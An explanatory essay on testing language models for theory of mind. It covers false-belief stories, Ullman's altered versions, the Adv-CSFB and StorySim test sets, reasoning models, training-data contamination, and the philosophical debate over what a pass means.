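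GPT-4's answers changed with the ending, so it could use the story to judge what the speaker knew. It was also much more reluctant than people to commit to an answer. After the neutral ending, it called the answer uncertain in 42 of 90 responses, while people did so in 28 of 303. Strachan and colleagues suggest that this caution may come from training meant to stop the model from making things up.

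In November 2023, Holl-Etten and colleagues found that GPT-4 came close to human accuracy on the adult version of the faux pas test. In a pilot, the GPT models had tended to offer several possible answers, so the researchers worded their prompts to discourage vague or rambling replies. GPT-4's better result fits the explanation that caution had lowered its earlier score, although the stories and scoring also differed. Their version included ten control stories without a faux pas, but the 60-point score counted only the ten stories with one, so a model that found a faux pas in every story, as LLaMA2-70B did, would not have lost points for it.

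## Altered stories and what a failure shows

An altered story is a standard test story with a detail changed in a way that should change the answer. Ullman published eight of them in February 2023, the same month Kosinski released his first results. Ullman tested the same GPT-3.5 model as Kosinski and, like him, compared the probabilities of the next word. If the model had worked out what the characters Sam and John believed, its answers should have changed when the story gave these characters a way to know the truth.

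### Ullman's eight stories

Four of the stories alter the popcorn story and four alter the cat story. The table gives the probability of the word that is correct in the unaltered story ("chocolate" or "basket"). The second column gives it for the sentence about what the character believes or thinks, and the third for the less direct sentence about what Sam loves eating or where the character will look.

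| Story | Belief | Loves eating, or will look |
|---|---|---|
| **Popcorn story, unaltered** | 99% | 82% |
| The bag is transparent | 95% | 36% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% | 78% |
| A friend has told Sam what is inside, and she believes it | 97% | 81% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% | 63% |
| **Cat story, unaltered** | 98% | 98% |
| The containers are a glass chest and a transparent box | 94% | 90% |
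| The cat is *on* the containers, and John looks around the room | 97% | 74% |
| Mark phones John to say he is going to move the cat | 97% | 94% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% | 54% |

On the altered stories, GPT-3.5 favoured the old answer in 15 cases out of 16. The exception is in the transparent-bag result, which Ullman corrected after finding a stray space in his prompt. There, GPT-3.5 favoured "popcorn" as what Sam loves eating, but not as what she believes is in the bag.

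The probabilities also show that the model responded to some of the changes. The probability of the old answer hardly changed in the direct sentence, but in the less direct one it fell by 46 percentage points when the bag became transparent and by 44 when the question was about Mark. What other people told the characters made almost no difference.

Some of the stories are open to dispute. If Sam can neither read the label nor see inside, she has no reason to expect either chocolate or popcorn, so neither answer is right. In the telephone story, John is told what happened while he was away, yet the story still ends with the statement that he doesn't know. Ullman considered the defence that Sam might have stopped believing her friend after reading the label, but he thought it simpler to suppose that small changes cause the model to fail.

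Ullman also tried versions in which errors are harder to excuse. GPT-3.5 still failed when the cat's tail stuck out of the box and John looked carefully around the room, and when John had phoned Mark to ask him to move the cat. Ullman did not list everything he tried, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from his paper. He did report that GPT-3.5 was especially likely to go by the label when the character read it at the end of the story.

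### Whether one failure outweighs a hundred passes

Ullman anticipates the objection that a few failures matter little compared with many passes. He imagines a machine that is said to have learned to multiply, although some people suspect it has memorised questions and answers. It gets 100 questions such as 5 × 5 and 3 × 7 right, then fails completely on 213 × 261. Its average is above 99%, but Ullman argues that the average is the wrong summary, because a general method of multiplying would also work on larger numbers.

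The argument works for this example. A memorised table and a general method both give the right answer to every small product, so the 100 passes do not favour either explanation. If a machine with a general method would get 213 × 261 right 95% of the time, and a machine with a table would never get it right, the single failure divides the odds of a general method by 20.

That figure depends on how often a machine with the ability would fail anyway. Many people who can multiply would get 213 × 261 wrong if they had to answer at once without paper. If they failed 80% of the time, one failure would divide the odds that a person has the ability by only 1.25. The kind of error matters too. The right answer is 55,593, and someone who says 55,493 has probably multiplied and slipped, while someone who says 21 probably hasn't multiplied. A question can also be hard for an unrelated reason, as V ×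 V is for a child who can multiply but hasn't learned Roman numerals.

GPT-3.5 nearly always gave the answer to the familiar story, so its errors look more like 21 than like 55,493. This supports Ullman's view. We cannot tell from the example whether a transparent bag is like a larger number or like a Roman numeral. If GPT-3.5 failed several stories because it missed what transparency implies, those failures also count as only one piece of evidence.

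Even an informative failure shows only that a machine lacks a general method. It might still have a real method that works for two-digit numbers but fails on larger ones. Ullman recommends starting with a strong assumption that a model has no theory of mind, because people so readily see minds where there are none. That is a reason for a low starting estimate, but it doesn't make any particular failure more informative.

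### The enlarged set

Ullman chose not to publish a large test set, partly because developers could train models to pass it. Shapira and colleagues used his ideas to build one, called Adv-CSFB. It has 183 items based on Kosinski's 40 original stories, with up to four altered versions of each. One researcher wrote each new version and another checked it. The questions were multiple choice, and each score was the average for the two questions about a character's belief.

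GPT-4 scored 97.5% (39 of 40 answers) on the unaltered transfer stories, in which someone moves an object. It scored 83.3% when somebody had told the character about the move, and 68.8% when the question was about the person who moved the object. It scored 0% both when the containers were transparent and when "on" replaced "in".

Guessing between two containers would give about 50%, so GPT-4 was consistently choosing the wrong one. However, there were few stories. The published totals and percentages are consistent only with seven "on" stories. With seven failures in seven, the exact 95% confidence interval for GPT-4's accuracy runs from 0% to 41%, still far below its score on the standard stories.

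An older model, davinci-002, did much better on three of the altered kinds of story. It scored 93.8% on questions about the other person, 71.4% on the "on" stories and 66.7% on stories with transparent containers. It may not have been better at tracking beliefs, though, because a model that always named the object's real location would get all these altered stories right and every standard story wrong. Shapira and colleagues found that the newer models did better on standard stories. Scores on altered stories are hard to interpret without scores on the standard ones.

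The paper's text contradicts itself about the popcorn-type stories, which use transparent containers. It lists them both among the kinds of story on which newer models improved and among the kinds on which newer models got worse. Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, give the score on these stories as 18.8% for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and got about 20% when they repeated the test.

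Shapira and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may have contributed to the failures. A model trained this way may treat every detail in a prompt as important, and so give too much weight to a label that the character can't read. They also accept that the transparent-container stories require some knowledge of physics, which a blind baby would presumably lack too. They reply that models also did badly on ToMi, which they consider a purer test.

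### Kosinski's reply

Kosinski objected that Ullman had selected two of his 40 tasks and written eight stories that the model failed. He argued that finding a few stories a model can't solve does not show that there are none it can solve, or how common each kind is.

He is right about how common failures are, and Adv-CSFB partly fills that gap. But Ullman was asking how GPT-3.5 arrived at its right answers, and a few well-chosen stories can provide evidence about that. Ullman did not deny that it often answered correctly.

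Kosinski's other, more serious objection is that a model might fail the transparent-bag story because it doesn't understand transparency. He compares this to underprivileged children failing an intelligence test because they did not know what a regatta was.

GPT-4 passed two of Kosinski's controls that resemble Ullman's alterations, but it did worse when Sam looked inside the bag before reading the label (88.5%) than when a cousin phoned to tell her what was in it (99.6%). The order of events may explain some of this difference. The cousin's call comes at the end of the story, whereas in the other control, as in Ullman's story about the friend, the label comes last. A tester could check this by putting the cousin's call before Sam reads the label.

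### People fail some of them too

Ullman called his changes trivial and assumed they would not matter to anyone who has theory of mind. Strachan and colleagues tested this by giving altered stories to 757 people. The GPT models did as badly as in earlier studies, but people also failed on half of the alterations.

Some people also failed the altered stories, and nobody would conclude that they lack theory of mind. This weakens the argument that models lack it because they failed. But the models still did significantly worse, as Hu and colleagues point out. Strachan and colleagues could not say why either group failed. People and models might both have stuck to a familiar script, or they might have overlooked physical facts, such as that someone can see inside a transparent box.

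A single overall score for people is not enough, because it doesn't show which alterations they fail. If people and models fail the same alterations, the story itself is most likely the problem. If a model fails a story that almost everyone passes, the problem is more likely to be the model. Testers should give people the same text in the same format as the model, let them reread it, and report the results for each alteration separately. Each person should see only one version, because someone who has just read the standard story may answer the altered one out of habit.

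### What else an altered story demands

Hu and colleagues, including Ullman, take these objections seriously in their 2025 paper. They use the term "auxiliary demands" for whatever a test requires besides the ability in question. The transparent-bag story requires the reader to know what "transparent" means, to work out that Sam can see the popcorn, and to combine this with what the label says. A failure at any of these steps produces the same wrong answer as a failure to track beliefs.

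Hu and colleagues expect the problem to grow. As models improve, testers need harder stories to make them fail, and harder stories tend to be longer, with more characters, rarer words and more physical reasoning. Eventually the test may measure how well a model processes complicated text. Developmental psychologists have had a similar debate about children, some of whom fail a standard task but show signs of theory of mind on a less demanding one.

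Written stories create a further difficulty because readers generally assume that a writer mentions things for a reason, whereas a child watching a puppet show can ignore most of what is on the stage. Hu and colleagues illustrate this by adding a line to the transparent-bag story saying that Sam cannot smell or taste what is in the bag. The audience of a puppet show would take this for granted, but stating it in a text suggests that Sam has to rely on the label.

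The wording of one story in Adv-CSFB may mislead a model. A hard drive contains only audio files, "yet, confusingly", its label says "video files". A new engineer finds it, and her boss tells her to ignore the label. The answer marked correct is that she believes the drive contains audio. But "confusingly" suggests that somebody will be confused, and a model trained to pick up what users imply may conclude that the engineer is. People may be better at disregarding such hints when they know they are being tested.

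For some purposes, a failure matters whatever its cause. If a company wants to use a chatbot where a misunderstanding could hurt someone, it needs a model that can handle awkward wording as well as track beliefs. Hu and colleagues would accept the harshest test in that case. To study whether a model can track beliefs, they recommend that testers list each task's auxiliary demands, add controls for them, and measure how people do.

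### Finding the step that fails

Pi and colleagues did this with the transparent-container story. In one example, a container of ice cream is labelled "jam". Anna reads the label and is delighted, and the model has to say whether she loves eating ice cream or jam. The researchers added one missing step at a time to the text and looked for the point where the answers improved. They used 14 stories and collected 20 answers to each version of each story at temperature 1.

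| Wording | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The container is "transparent" | 22% | 20% |
| The container is "see-through" | 19% | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside it | 19% | 20% |
| Anna reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| Anna looks carefully at the container, then reads the label | 33% | 36% |
| Anna reads the label, looks, and recognizes what is inside | 54% | 90% |
| Anna reads the label, looks, and recognizes what the label says | not tested | 27% |
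| Anna reads the label, looks, and visualizes what is inside | not tested | 56% |

Explaining transparency made no difference, which counts against Kosinski's suggestion, although he was writing about an earlier GPT-3.5 model. Saying that Anna looked at the container helped somewhat. GPT-4 did well only when the text said that she recognized what was inside.

The last two rows show tests of other explanations for that jump. The extra sentence might make the label less tempting by putting more words between it and the question, but an almost identical sentence about recognizing the label raised the score only to 27%. Mentioning any mental state might also help, but using "visualizes" brought GPT-4 only slightly above chance. The researchers could not run these two tests on GPT-3.5 because the version they had used was no longer available.

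Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 failed to infer that someone who looks into a transparent container recognizes what is inside. They think the models do more than match patterns, because the new wordings were no closer to the familiar story than the old ones.

But the successful wording gives away much of the answer. If Anna recognizes what is inside, she knows that it is ice cream, and the model only has to connect that with her delight. GPT-4 failed to infer what a person knows from what that person sees, and this inference is itself part of theory of mind, as Pi and colleagues acknowledge. So their experiment shows that a failure on an altered story can have a specific cause, and in this case the cause counts against GPT-4's theory of mind. GPT-5.1's weak score on the See-Know Task, described earlier, suggests that a much newer model also had difficulty with this inference.

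Further comparisons could separate the remaining explanations. These are for the transparent popcorn bag:

| Possible cause of the failure | Comparison that would reveal it |
|---|---|
| The model does not use the fact that the bag is transparent | Replace Sam with a camera, and ask which food the photograph shows |
| It does not infer belief from sight | State that Sam recognizes the popcorn |
| It gives too much weight to whatever the text mentions | Remove words such as "yet", or describe the label in neutral terms |
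| It follows the familiar plot | Use the same facts in a story without labels or containers |
| The question is unclear | Give people the same text |

The camera version is based on the photograph task that psychologists use with children. It requires the same physical reasoning as the story about Sam but involves no beliefs. If a model is right about the photograph 95% of the time and about Sam 20% of the time, transparency does not explain its failure on Sam. If it scores 20% on both, that failure is little evidence of how well it reasons about beliefs.

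### Which alterations newer models pass

Models that write out their reasoning before answering have since passed most of Ullman's alterations. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote a new story for each of the eight alterations, in case the originals were in the models' training data. A model earned full marks for a right answer with sound reasoning, and half marks if its answer was nearly right or it changed its answer when asked to explain. The first column of scores below averages the marks for the four popcorn-type stories and the telephone story.

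| Model | Popcorn-type and telephone stories | Transparent containers | "On" for "in" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, with reasoning | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Grok-3-mini | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 85% | 50% | 0% |
| Claude, without reasoning | 70% | 0% | 0% |

The published scores leave out the story about the person who moved the object. Each score comes from a single new story, so the table has the same weakness as any single-prompt test. Some of the questions are also unclear. GPT-5 got no marks for a question about which way Jake will turn on his drive to Leiden. Jake does not know the way and cannot read the road sign, and the story does not give enough information to answer the question.

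The zeros for "on" should also be read with care. Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. Adu comes back into the room, and the question is where he will look for the flower. In Ullman's version, John looks around the room first. The new version drops that sentence but still says that Adu doesn't know what happened while he was away. A reader who answers "the chest" may be picturing Adu as he walks through the door, before he has looked around. De Haan and colleagues report no human scores for this story, so it is hard to say how serious a mistake that answer is.

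In the summary of its reasoning, Claude called the story a "classic false belief task" and concluded that Adu would go to the chest. This looks like pattern-following, but De Haan and colleagues prefer the explanation that the change is obvious only to someone who can picture the room. Adding the missing steps one at a time, as Pi and colleagues did, would help decide between these explanations.

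De Haan and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to better models overall, and partly to reasoning that makes models more reliable at finding answers they could already reach. They do not think the models have acquired a new kind of theory of mind. This fits one of their examples, in which Jake puts toys in a shoe box and labels it "nike shoes" himself. Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake would believe the label. When the researchers asked why, it changed its answer, pointing out that Jake had packed the box. The question "Why?" may have acted as a hint, but Claude needed no new facts to correct its answer.

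Reasoning also helped with questions that aren't about beliefs. One test mixes questions about characters' mental states with questions about the facts of a story. Claude scored 100% on it with reasoning and 92% without, and some of the marks it lost were on the factual questions.

Other results show how a gain on false-belief stories can mislead. De Haan and colleagues reprint scores that Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues published in 2025 for a reworded version of ToMi. Two of the models tested, o1 and o3-mini, are OpenAI reasoning models whose reasoning effort the user can adjust.

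| Model | False-belief questions | True-belief questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, without reasoning | 38.5% | 80.5% | 59.5% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 90.5% | 38.5% | 64.5% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64.0% |
| o1, low effort | 98.5% | 37.0% | 67.8% |
| o1, high effort | 97.0% | 49.0% | 73.0% |

As o3-mini reasoned for longer, it became more inclined to treat characters as mistaken. Its score on false-belief stories rose from 62.5% to nearly perfect, but its average did not change. A tester who used only false-belief stories would have mistaken this bias for improvement. More reasoning helped o1 on the true-belief questions, so the bias is not an inevitable result of reasoning.

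Two studies from February 2026 also found that reasoning had uneven effects. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) compared reasoning and non-reasoning models from the same series on three sets of theory-of-mind questions. The reasoning models did better on one set, ToMBench, and worse in every comparison on another, ToMATO. On the third, HiToM, they lost more comparisons than they won. Nickel, Schrewe and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Artificial Theory of Mind*, found that every model they tested did much worse on altered false-belief stories than on standard ones. Asking the models to reason step by step raised their scores overall but lowered them for some kinds of alteration.

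If the models had become better at tracking beliefs in general, their scores should have risen more evenly. The results fit better with an improvement in general problem-solving, which helps with some stories and causes errors on others. The models in the January study date from 2025, and newer ones may also pass the stories with transparent containers and those that replace "in" with "on". If they do, the camera version would help show whether they have become better at tracking beliefs in particular, because better general reasoning should also raise the score for the photograph.

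## Ruling out memory of the test

The reasoning models that now pass most of Ullman's altered stories were released after he published the stories, so their training data may have included the stories or text about them, which researchers call contamination. De Haan and colleagues wrote new stories for this reason, but new stories rule out only some of the ways a model could have been exposed to a test.

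| What the model met in training | Example | Would a new story of the same kind expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| The test story itself | The popcorn story, with its answers | Yes |
| The same pattern with other names and objects | A bottle of beer labelled "wine" | No |
| Text that explains the test | An article saying that Sally will look in the basket, and why | No |
| Deliberate practice on such tasks | Thousands of false-belief stories with answers, which a developer generated | No |
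| Updates after published failures | Ullman's transparent bag, with the right answer | Only if the model learned nothing that carries over to similar stories |

A story can also become contaminated after its first use. The popcorn story was new when Kosinski's assistants wrote it. Since then, MIT Technology Review and others have printed it with the answers, so passing it today is very weak evidence that a chatbot has theory of mind.

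### "Again and again and again"

Marcus and Davis raised the problem in an online post in February 2023, soon after Kosinski released his first results. Bjarnason (2023), in *How Not to Test GPT-3*, a short note named after the post, quotes their main point, that GPT-3 "has almost certainly read about this experiment again and again and again". The literature on false belief was already large in 2001, when Wellman and colleagues pooled 178 studies. Marcus and Davis also showed failures on a story about a moved bookmark and on one in Spanish. A model might well fail in Spanish because it relied on remembered English text, but it might also fail because its Spanish was weaker than its English.

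In *Are A.I. Text Generators Thinking Like Humans*, an article from Stanford's business school, Gilson (2023) reports Kosinski's answer that he had customized the tests to make them unfamiliar to the models. The assistants who wrote the tests did not know his hypothesis, which guards against their writing stories to produce the result he expected. But the stories could still be familiar to a model, because they were new versions of the two classic tasks.

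Gilson's account also suggests that the popcorn-type stories were less new than they seemed. Kosinski had tried 20 of them on early versions of GPT, put the project aside when the models did badly, and returned to it in January 2023. If he sent the stories through OpenAI's service the first time, the company had the text before it released GPT-3.5. There is no sign that OpenAI trained on it, and the prompts did not include the right answers. But a tester who wants to be sure that a story is new to a model should use one they have never sent to the model's developer.

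### Why new nouns are not enough

Shapira and colleagues set two of Kosinski's popcorn-type stories side by side to show how much they share. With the popcorn story added, the match looks like this:

| Part of the story | Bag | Bottle | Hard drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is inside | Popcorn, no chocolate | Beer, no wine | Audio files, no video files |
| What the label says | "Yet", it says "chocolate" | "Yet", it says "wine" | "Yet, confusingly", it says "video files" |
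| Who finds it | Sam, who has never seen it before | Mark, who has never seen it before | An engineer, who has never seen it before |
| How the story ends | She reads the label | He reads the label | She reads the label |

Some of the wording is identical in all three stories, and where it differs, the words have the same function, as "full of" and "contains" do. A model that had learned to finish such stories with what is written on the label would get the belief question right in all three, regardless of what the container held.

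A model can also recognise the pattern in a new story and answer wrongly because of it, as Claude may have done with De Haan and colleagues' story about a flower on a chest.

Kosinski later argued that his true-belief controls and reversed stories address memorization, because a model that had memorized solutions would still need something like theory of mind to adapt them to stories in which the character knows the truth. This is a good argument against a model that only recalls how such stories end, since the remembered ending would be wrong for most of the controls. It is weaker against a model whose training included explanations of the test. An article on the Sally-Anne task typically says that Sally will look in the basket because she did not see the marble move, and the same explanation can be used to predict where she will look if she did see it move. A model that can apply this explanation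 to unfamiliar stories has learned something general, and it is not obvious that this should still be called memory.

Kosinski also found a correlation of 0.98 between the 11 models' scores on his two kinds of task. He took this as a sign that a single factor, such as an ability to detect false beliefs, explained both. But better memory for the research literature would also raise both scores together. The models ranged from GPT-1 to GPT-4, and the larger, later ones were probably better at remembering text.

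Results also depend on who writes the stories. GPT-3.5 failed five of the six stories that Davis wrote in the same month, although they were as new as Kosinski's. Newly written stories can differ a little or a lot from the text a model was trained on.

### Searching for the test, or hiding it

Developers can search the training data for runs of words that also occur in the test. OpenAI said it had done this for the exams it gave GPT-4, according to MIT Technology Review. This search finds copies, but it can miss paraphrases and translations, and it isn't designed to find the same plot with different objects. With a closed model, outsiders have to take the developer's word for the result.

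Another check compares a model's performance on material from before and after its training data ends. Horace He, a machine-learning engineer, gave GPT-4 programming problems from a competition website. It solved all ten problems from before 2021 and none of the ten later ones. If all 20 were equally hard for GPT-4 and it solved ten, the chance that those would be the ten older ones is 1 in 184,756. Something made the older problems easier for GPT-4, and memory is the obvious candidate.

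That comparison works because each programming problem needs its own solution. But a false-belief story written today has the same solution as one from 1983, so its date guarantees only that the exact text is new.

Testers can also keep their stories secret. When OpenAI and Microsoft tested GPT-4 on medical exams, they used paywalled questions to avoid any that were in the training data, though the data could still have included similar ones. But when stories are secret, readers can't check the scoring. Readers couldn't have noticed the faulty question about Juanita's bag in *ToMChallenges* if Ma and colleagues had kept their prompts to themselves. Testing a hosted chatbot also reveals the stories to the company that runs it. A reasonable compromise is to keep the stories private until the test is over, publish all of them with the results, and write new ones for the next test.

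A more ambitious approach is to invent a new kind of test. Taylor Webb, a psychologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, tested whether GPT-3 could reason by analogy. He took a well-known puzzle in which people complete a pattern of shapes and turned the shapes into sequences of numbers, a format he had never seen before. Melanie Mitchell praised the study but objected that the number version removes the visual side of the puzzle, so solving it is not the same as solving the original. Theory-of-mind testers face the same trade-off. If a test differs more from the Sally-Anne task, a model is less likely to have been trained on it, but decades of results from children are less useful for interpreting a pass.

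### Stories written by a program

*Language Models Might Not Understand You* (Getachew and Saparov, 2025) introduced StorySim, a program that generates stories largely at random. The tester fixes the few events that matter, and the program fills in the rest. In a typical story, Bob and Alice meet in one room, and Bob sees Alice go to a second room. Later she moves to a third room without his knowledge. The tester asks where Bob thinks Alice is, and the right answer is the second room. Characters can see only what happens in the room they are in, so the answer follows from the list of events and needs no human judgement.

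Getachew and Saparov used StorySim to make a five-event copy of the Sally-Anne story and compared it with random stories of the same length. They tested GPT-4 and DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1.

| Story | GPT-4 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the Sally-Anne story | 100% | 100% |
| Random story with five events | 75% | 87% |

Getachew and Saparov used 100 stories in several of their other experiments. If each score here also came from 100 stories, GPT-4's exact 95% confidence interval would be 65% to 83% on the random stories and 96% to 100% on the copy, and chance would be a poor explanation of the gap. They conclude that the Sally-Anne story is no longer a good test.

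Both models were still right most of the time on stories that were almost certainly not in their training data. Guessing would give 50% even if only two rooms were plausible in each story. So recall of particular stories can't explain most of the passes, though familiarity may well have turned a good score into a perfect one. The random stories may also have been harder because their events didn't necessarily follow the tidy order of the original.

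People do not seem to find such stories hard. Twelve students who each saw 50 of them averaged 96%. Their stories came from a different experiment and had 100 events each, so their score is not directly comparable with the models' 75% and 87%. If anything, people should find the short stories easier, which would make the models' errors look worse.

Getachew and Saparov also searched for the text of their longer stories in C4, a large public collection of web pages that developers often use to train models. They found no matching run of five words. This makes it less likely that a model had seen copies of the stories, but C4 dates from 2019 and is only part of what a recent model learns from. The search also could not detect the same plots told in different words.

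One of their experiments counts against a simple memory explanation. They reasoned that a model's training data might include stories with a few characters, but hardly any with many. If the model relied on that training, adding characters should have lowered its score. But the number of characters made almost no difference to GPT-4's and R1's scores on questions about where one person thinks another is.

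The longer stories again create auxiliary demands. GPT-4's most common error was to reply that it did not have enough information, while R1 often ran out of room for its written reasoning before reaching an answer. Confusing what Bob knows with what is true would not produce either error. When the models named a wrong room, it was most often the first room where the characters had met.

In a 2026 revision, Getachew and Saparov added newer models and asked about beliefs about beliefs in stories with 100 events. GPT-5.4 and GPT-4 scored only nine percentage points apart, although about two years separate the models. All the models did better on a factual question with the same answer as the belief question, such as where Alice went when she, Bob and Charlie were in the same room. This suggests they could follow the stories, but the factual question also identifies the moment that matters, which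 the models have to find for themselves when answering the belief question.

Melanie Sclar and colleagues also generate stories by program, using ExploreToM, a system they published in 2024. According to Getachew and Saparov, ExploreToM works out the events first and then has a language model turn them into a story, whereas StorySim builds its sentences from templates. Stories written by a language model should read more naturally, but Getachew and Saparov found that models often failed to keep to the events they were given. If a story departs from those events, the answer marked correct may be wrong.

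### Training on the failures

Ullman said he did not publish a systematic test along with his eight stories because a program that can generate unlimited test stories can also generate unlimited practice material. He suspected that language models might learn to cover more and more of the possible examples without learning to reason about minds. A full list of their failures would then help them pass future tests, and researchers would still not know what the models had learned. In a footnote, he apologised that his own paper was probably "shooting future researchers in the foot". Shapira and colleagues soon put a systematic test, Adv-CSFB, online.

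Hu and colleagues call one form of this problem "training away". Somebody shows that a model fails on a certain story, and the developer updates the model on that story without changing how it works in general. Their example is like Ullman's multiplying machine, which only looks up answers in a table. Whenever it gets a product wrong, someone adds the right answer to the table, so its score rises although it never learns to multiply. Training away can make a single model seem to improve over time, unlike other kinds of contamination, which can make a new model look better than an old one.

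Hu and colleagues say that writing new items does not rule out memory of the test. That seems too strong for the first use of an item, because a machine that only looks up answers in a multiplication table would fail any product missing from the table. Their point does hold for a series of tests, because each new story that testers send to a closed model may go into the next update, and nobody outside the company can tell whether it did.

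If developers had trained the 2025 models on all of Ullman's own alterations, the models should have passed every kind about equally well. Instead, they nearly always failed the kinds with transparent containers and with "on" in place of "in", though both had been public for just as long as the rest. These uneven scores suggest that developers probably didn't drill the models on the whole list, though they may have trained them on some of the examples.

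Hu and colleagues recommend using openly accessible models. A tester who runs a saved copy privately can rule out later updates and keep the stories secret, but still doesn't know what the developer trained the model on before release. Testers can learn that only if the developer also publishes the training data. Researchers could then search it for explanations of the Sally-Anne task as well as copies of the test.

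### Whether the ability "emerged"

Kosinski suggests that theory of mind may have "spontaneously emerged" in language models. A test score cannot establish this, because it doesn't show how a model came to have an ability. A developer who had deliberately trained a model on false-belief stories could get the same score. Hu and colleagues argue that outsiders can't tell whether a closed model's new success comes from better reasoning or from training on the test. If they are right, outsiders also can't tell whether an ability emerged spontaneously.

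Kosinski replies that exposure to somewhat similar tasks is "inevitable and central to our argument". He argues that theory of mind may arise because the training text is full of descriptions of mental states and of characters with false beliefs, rather than at random. He adds that people seem to learn in a similar way. Those with very little exposure to language acquire theory of mind late, and the ability correlates with taking part in family discussions and with reading fiction about mental states.

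*Do Large Language Models Know What Humans Know?* (2022) used GPT-3 to test how far exposure to language could explain the human ability to reason about others' beliefs. The researchers gave GPT-3 and people a written false-belief task. Both were sensitive to what the characters believed, but GPT-3 did not fully match people's answers. The researchers concluded that language may explain part of how people learn to reason about minds, but not all of it. This gives Kosinski's comparison some support.

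His reply works for exposure to ordinary stories but not for exposure to the test's answers. A psychologist would normally test a child who had heard many stories about tricksters, but not one whose teacher had read out the Sally-Anne task with its solution. Kosinski himself calls task exposure a major problem in psychological testing. A chatbot's training data probably contains both kinds of text, and if the model is closed, outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

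An experiment with open training data could help show whether a model's success depends on having read about the test. Researchers would remove all text about false-belief tests, train a second model on what remained, and give both models the same random stories. If the second did as well as the first, ordinary language would have been enough. Deciding what to remove would be difficult, because ordinary stories such as *Hansel and Gretel* also involve false belief. A filter strict enough to catch every disguised Sally-Anne story might also remove the text from which Kosinski thinks the ability comes.

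## Whether a pass means the same for a machine as for a child

Suppose a chatbot correctly answers questions about hundreds of new stories, does as well as people on the controls and the altered versions, and learned from text that contained nothing about false-belief tests. Luck, selection, memory and the known shortcuts would then be poor explanations of its success. Psychologists would credit a child who did all this with theory of mind, but researchers disagree about whether to credit the chatbot with it too.

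### Kosinski's dilemma

In early versions of his paper, Kosinski considered whether GPT-3.5 had solved his tasks through some unknown pattern in language, without using theory of mind. He thought that would be extraordinary, since even the psychologists who designed the tasks seemed not to have noticed such a pattern. It would also cast doubt on decades of research on children. If a machine can pass without theory of mind, he asked, "how can we be sure that humans cannot do so, too?"

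Ullman restated this as a dilemma. Written out, it has three premises:

1. Some language models pass the standard tests.
2. If the standard tests are valid, whatever passes them has theory of mind.
3. If the tests are not valid, they never showed that people have it either.

The conclusion that either some models have theory of mind or psychologists have to rethink their tests depends on two premises. The first is that models pass those tests, and the second is that the tests are valid for whoever takes them. Ullman denied that GPT-3.5 passes, but expected that later models might. His more lasting objection is that a test's validity also depends on who takes it.

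Ullman wrote that Kosinski accepted the tests and therefore the conclusion about models. By 2024 Kosinski was more guarded, and his final paper no longer presents the choice in this form. He thinks memory and language patterns probably explain some of the right answers, and that the models may have reached others by tracking what the characters believed. The abstract in PNAS still refers only to a "ToM-like ability".

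Kosinski directs most of his argument about what a pass means at the philosopher John Searle. Searle imagined an English speaker in a room who answers messages in Chinese by following written instructions. People outside might think the person understands Chinese, but he understands none of it, and Searle concluded that a computer running a program doesn't understand language either. Kosinski agrees that nobody in the room understands Chinese, but thinks the room is a misleading picture of a neural network.

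Kosinski asks the reader to imagine a copy of a Chinese speaker's brain in which a tiny version of Searle's room replaces each neuron. The operator in each room follows instructions that reproduce exactly what the neuron did. No operator understands Chinese, but he holds that the whole copy does, and that it has theory of mind. He then imagines building that copy up from a single room. At a few million rooms, he trains the network to predict the next word of Chinese text, and he keeps adding and rearranging rooms until the copy is complete. He concludes that theory of mind must appear somewhere along the way, and leaves it to the reader to decide whether today's models have reached that point.

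This is a reasonable answer to someone who thinks that no machine could have theory of mind, but Ullman believes that any human mental ability could in principle be reproduced in silicon. The thought experiment also doesn't help much in judging a particular model that has passed a test. The finished copy deserves credit because it does what the brain does, neuron by neuron, and nobody has shown that a language model does the same.

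### Why it matters who takes the test

Ullman points out that it would be rude to ignore a person who said "have a nice day", but we can ignore the same words from a sensor-triggered recording. We take into account what produced them.

He cites the philosopher Ned Block, who argued in 1981 that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how it is produced. Block imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation up to a certain length and finds each reply by looking up the conversation so far. It would talk as well as a person, but only by searching a list, so the intelligence in its replies would belong to the people who wrote the list.

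Nobody could build Block's machine, because even with only ten sensible replies at each of 50 turns, its list would have to hold 10^50 conversations. A language model can't work this way either, because it can answer questions about far more stories than it could store. Block's example shows that good answers don't guarantee intelligence, but it doesn't show that a real model's good answers are likely to come from a stored list.

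Hu and colleagues give an example that is closer to Kosinski's dilemma. In the mirror test, an experimenter marks a child's or an animal's forehead with a red dot and provides a mirror. If the child or animal then touches its own forehead, that counts as a sign that it recognizes itself. Suppose an engineer programs a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot passes, and the engineer announces that either the robot recognizes itself or the mirror test is no good for children. Neither conclusion follows, because children don't pass the test by running the engineer's program.

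The robot example shows that this form of argument is faulty, but it is not evidence about how chatbots work. We know the robot's rule because an engineer wrote it, whereas nobody wrote the rules that a language model follows. A simple control would also reveal the robot's lack of understanding, since the robot would touch its own forehead on seeing a dot on somebody else's. A model that has passed many controls can't be as simple as the robot.

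Tiehen (2026), in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, describes Ullman's objection as one about construct validity, or whether a test measures the ability it is meant to. A pass is evidence of theory of mind only under some assumptions about how the test-taker works. Similarly, a man can test positive on a pregnancy test because certain tumours produce the hormone it detects. Doctors don't conclude that he is pregnant or that the test is useless for women.

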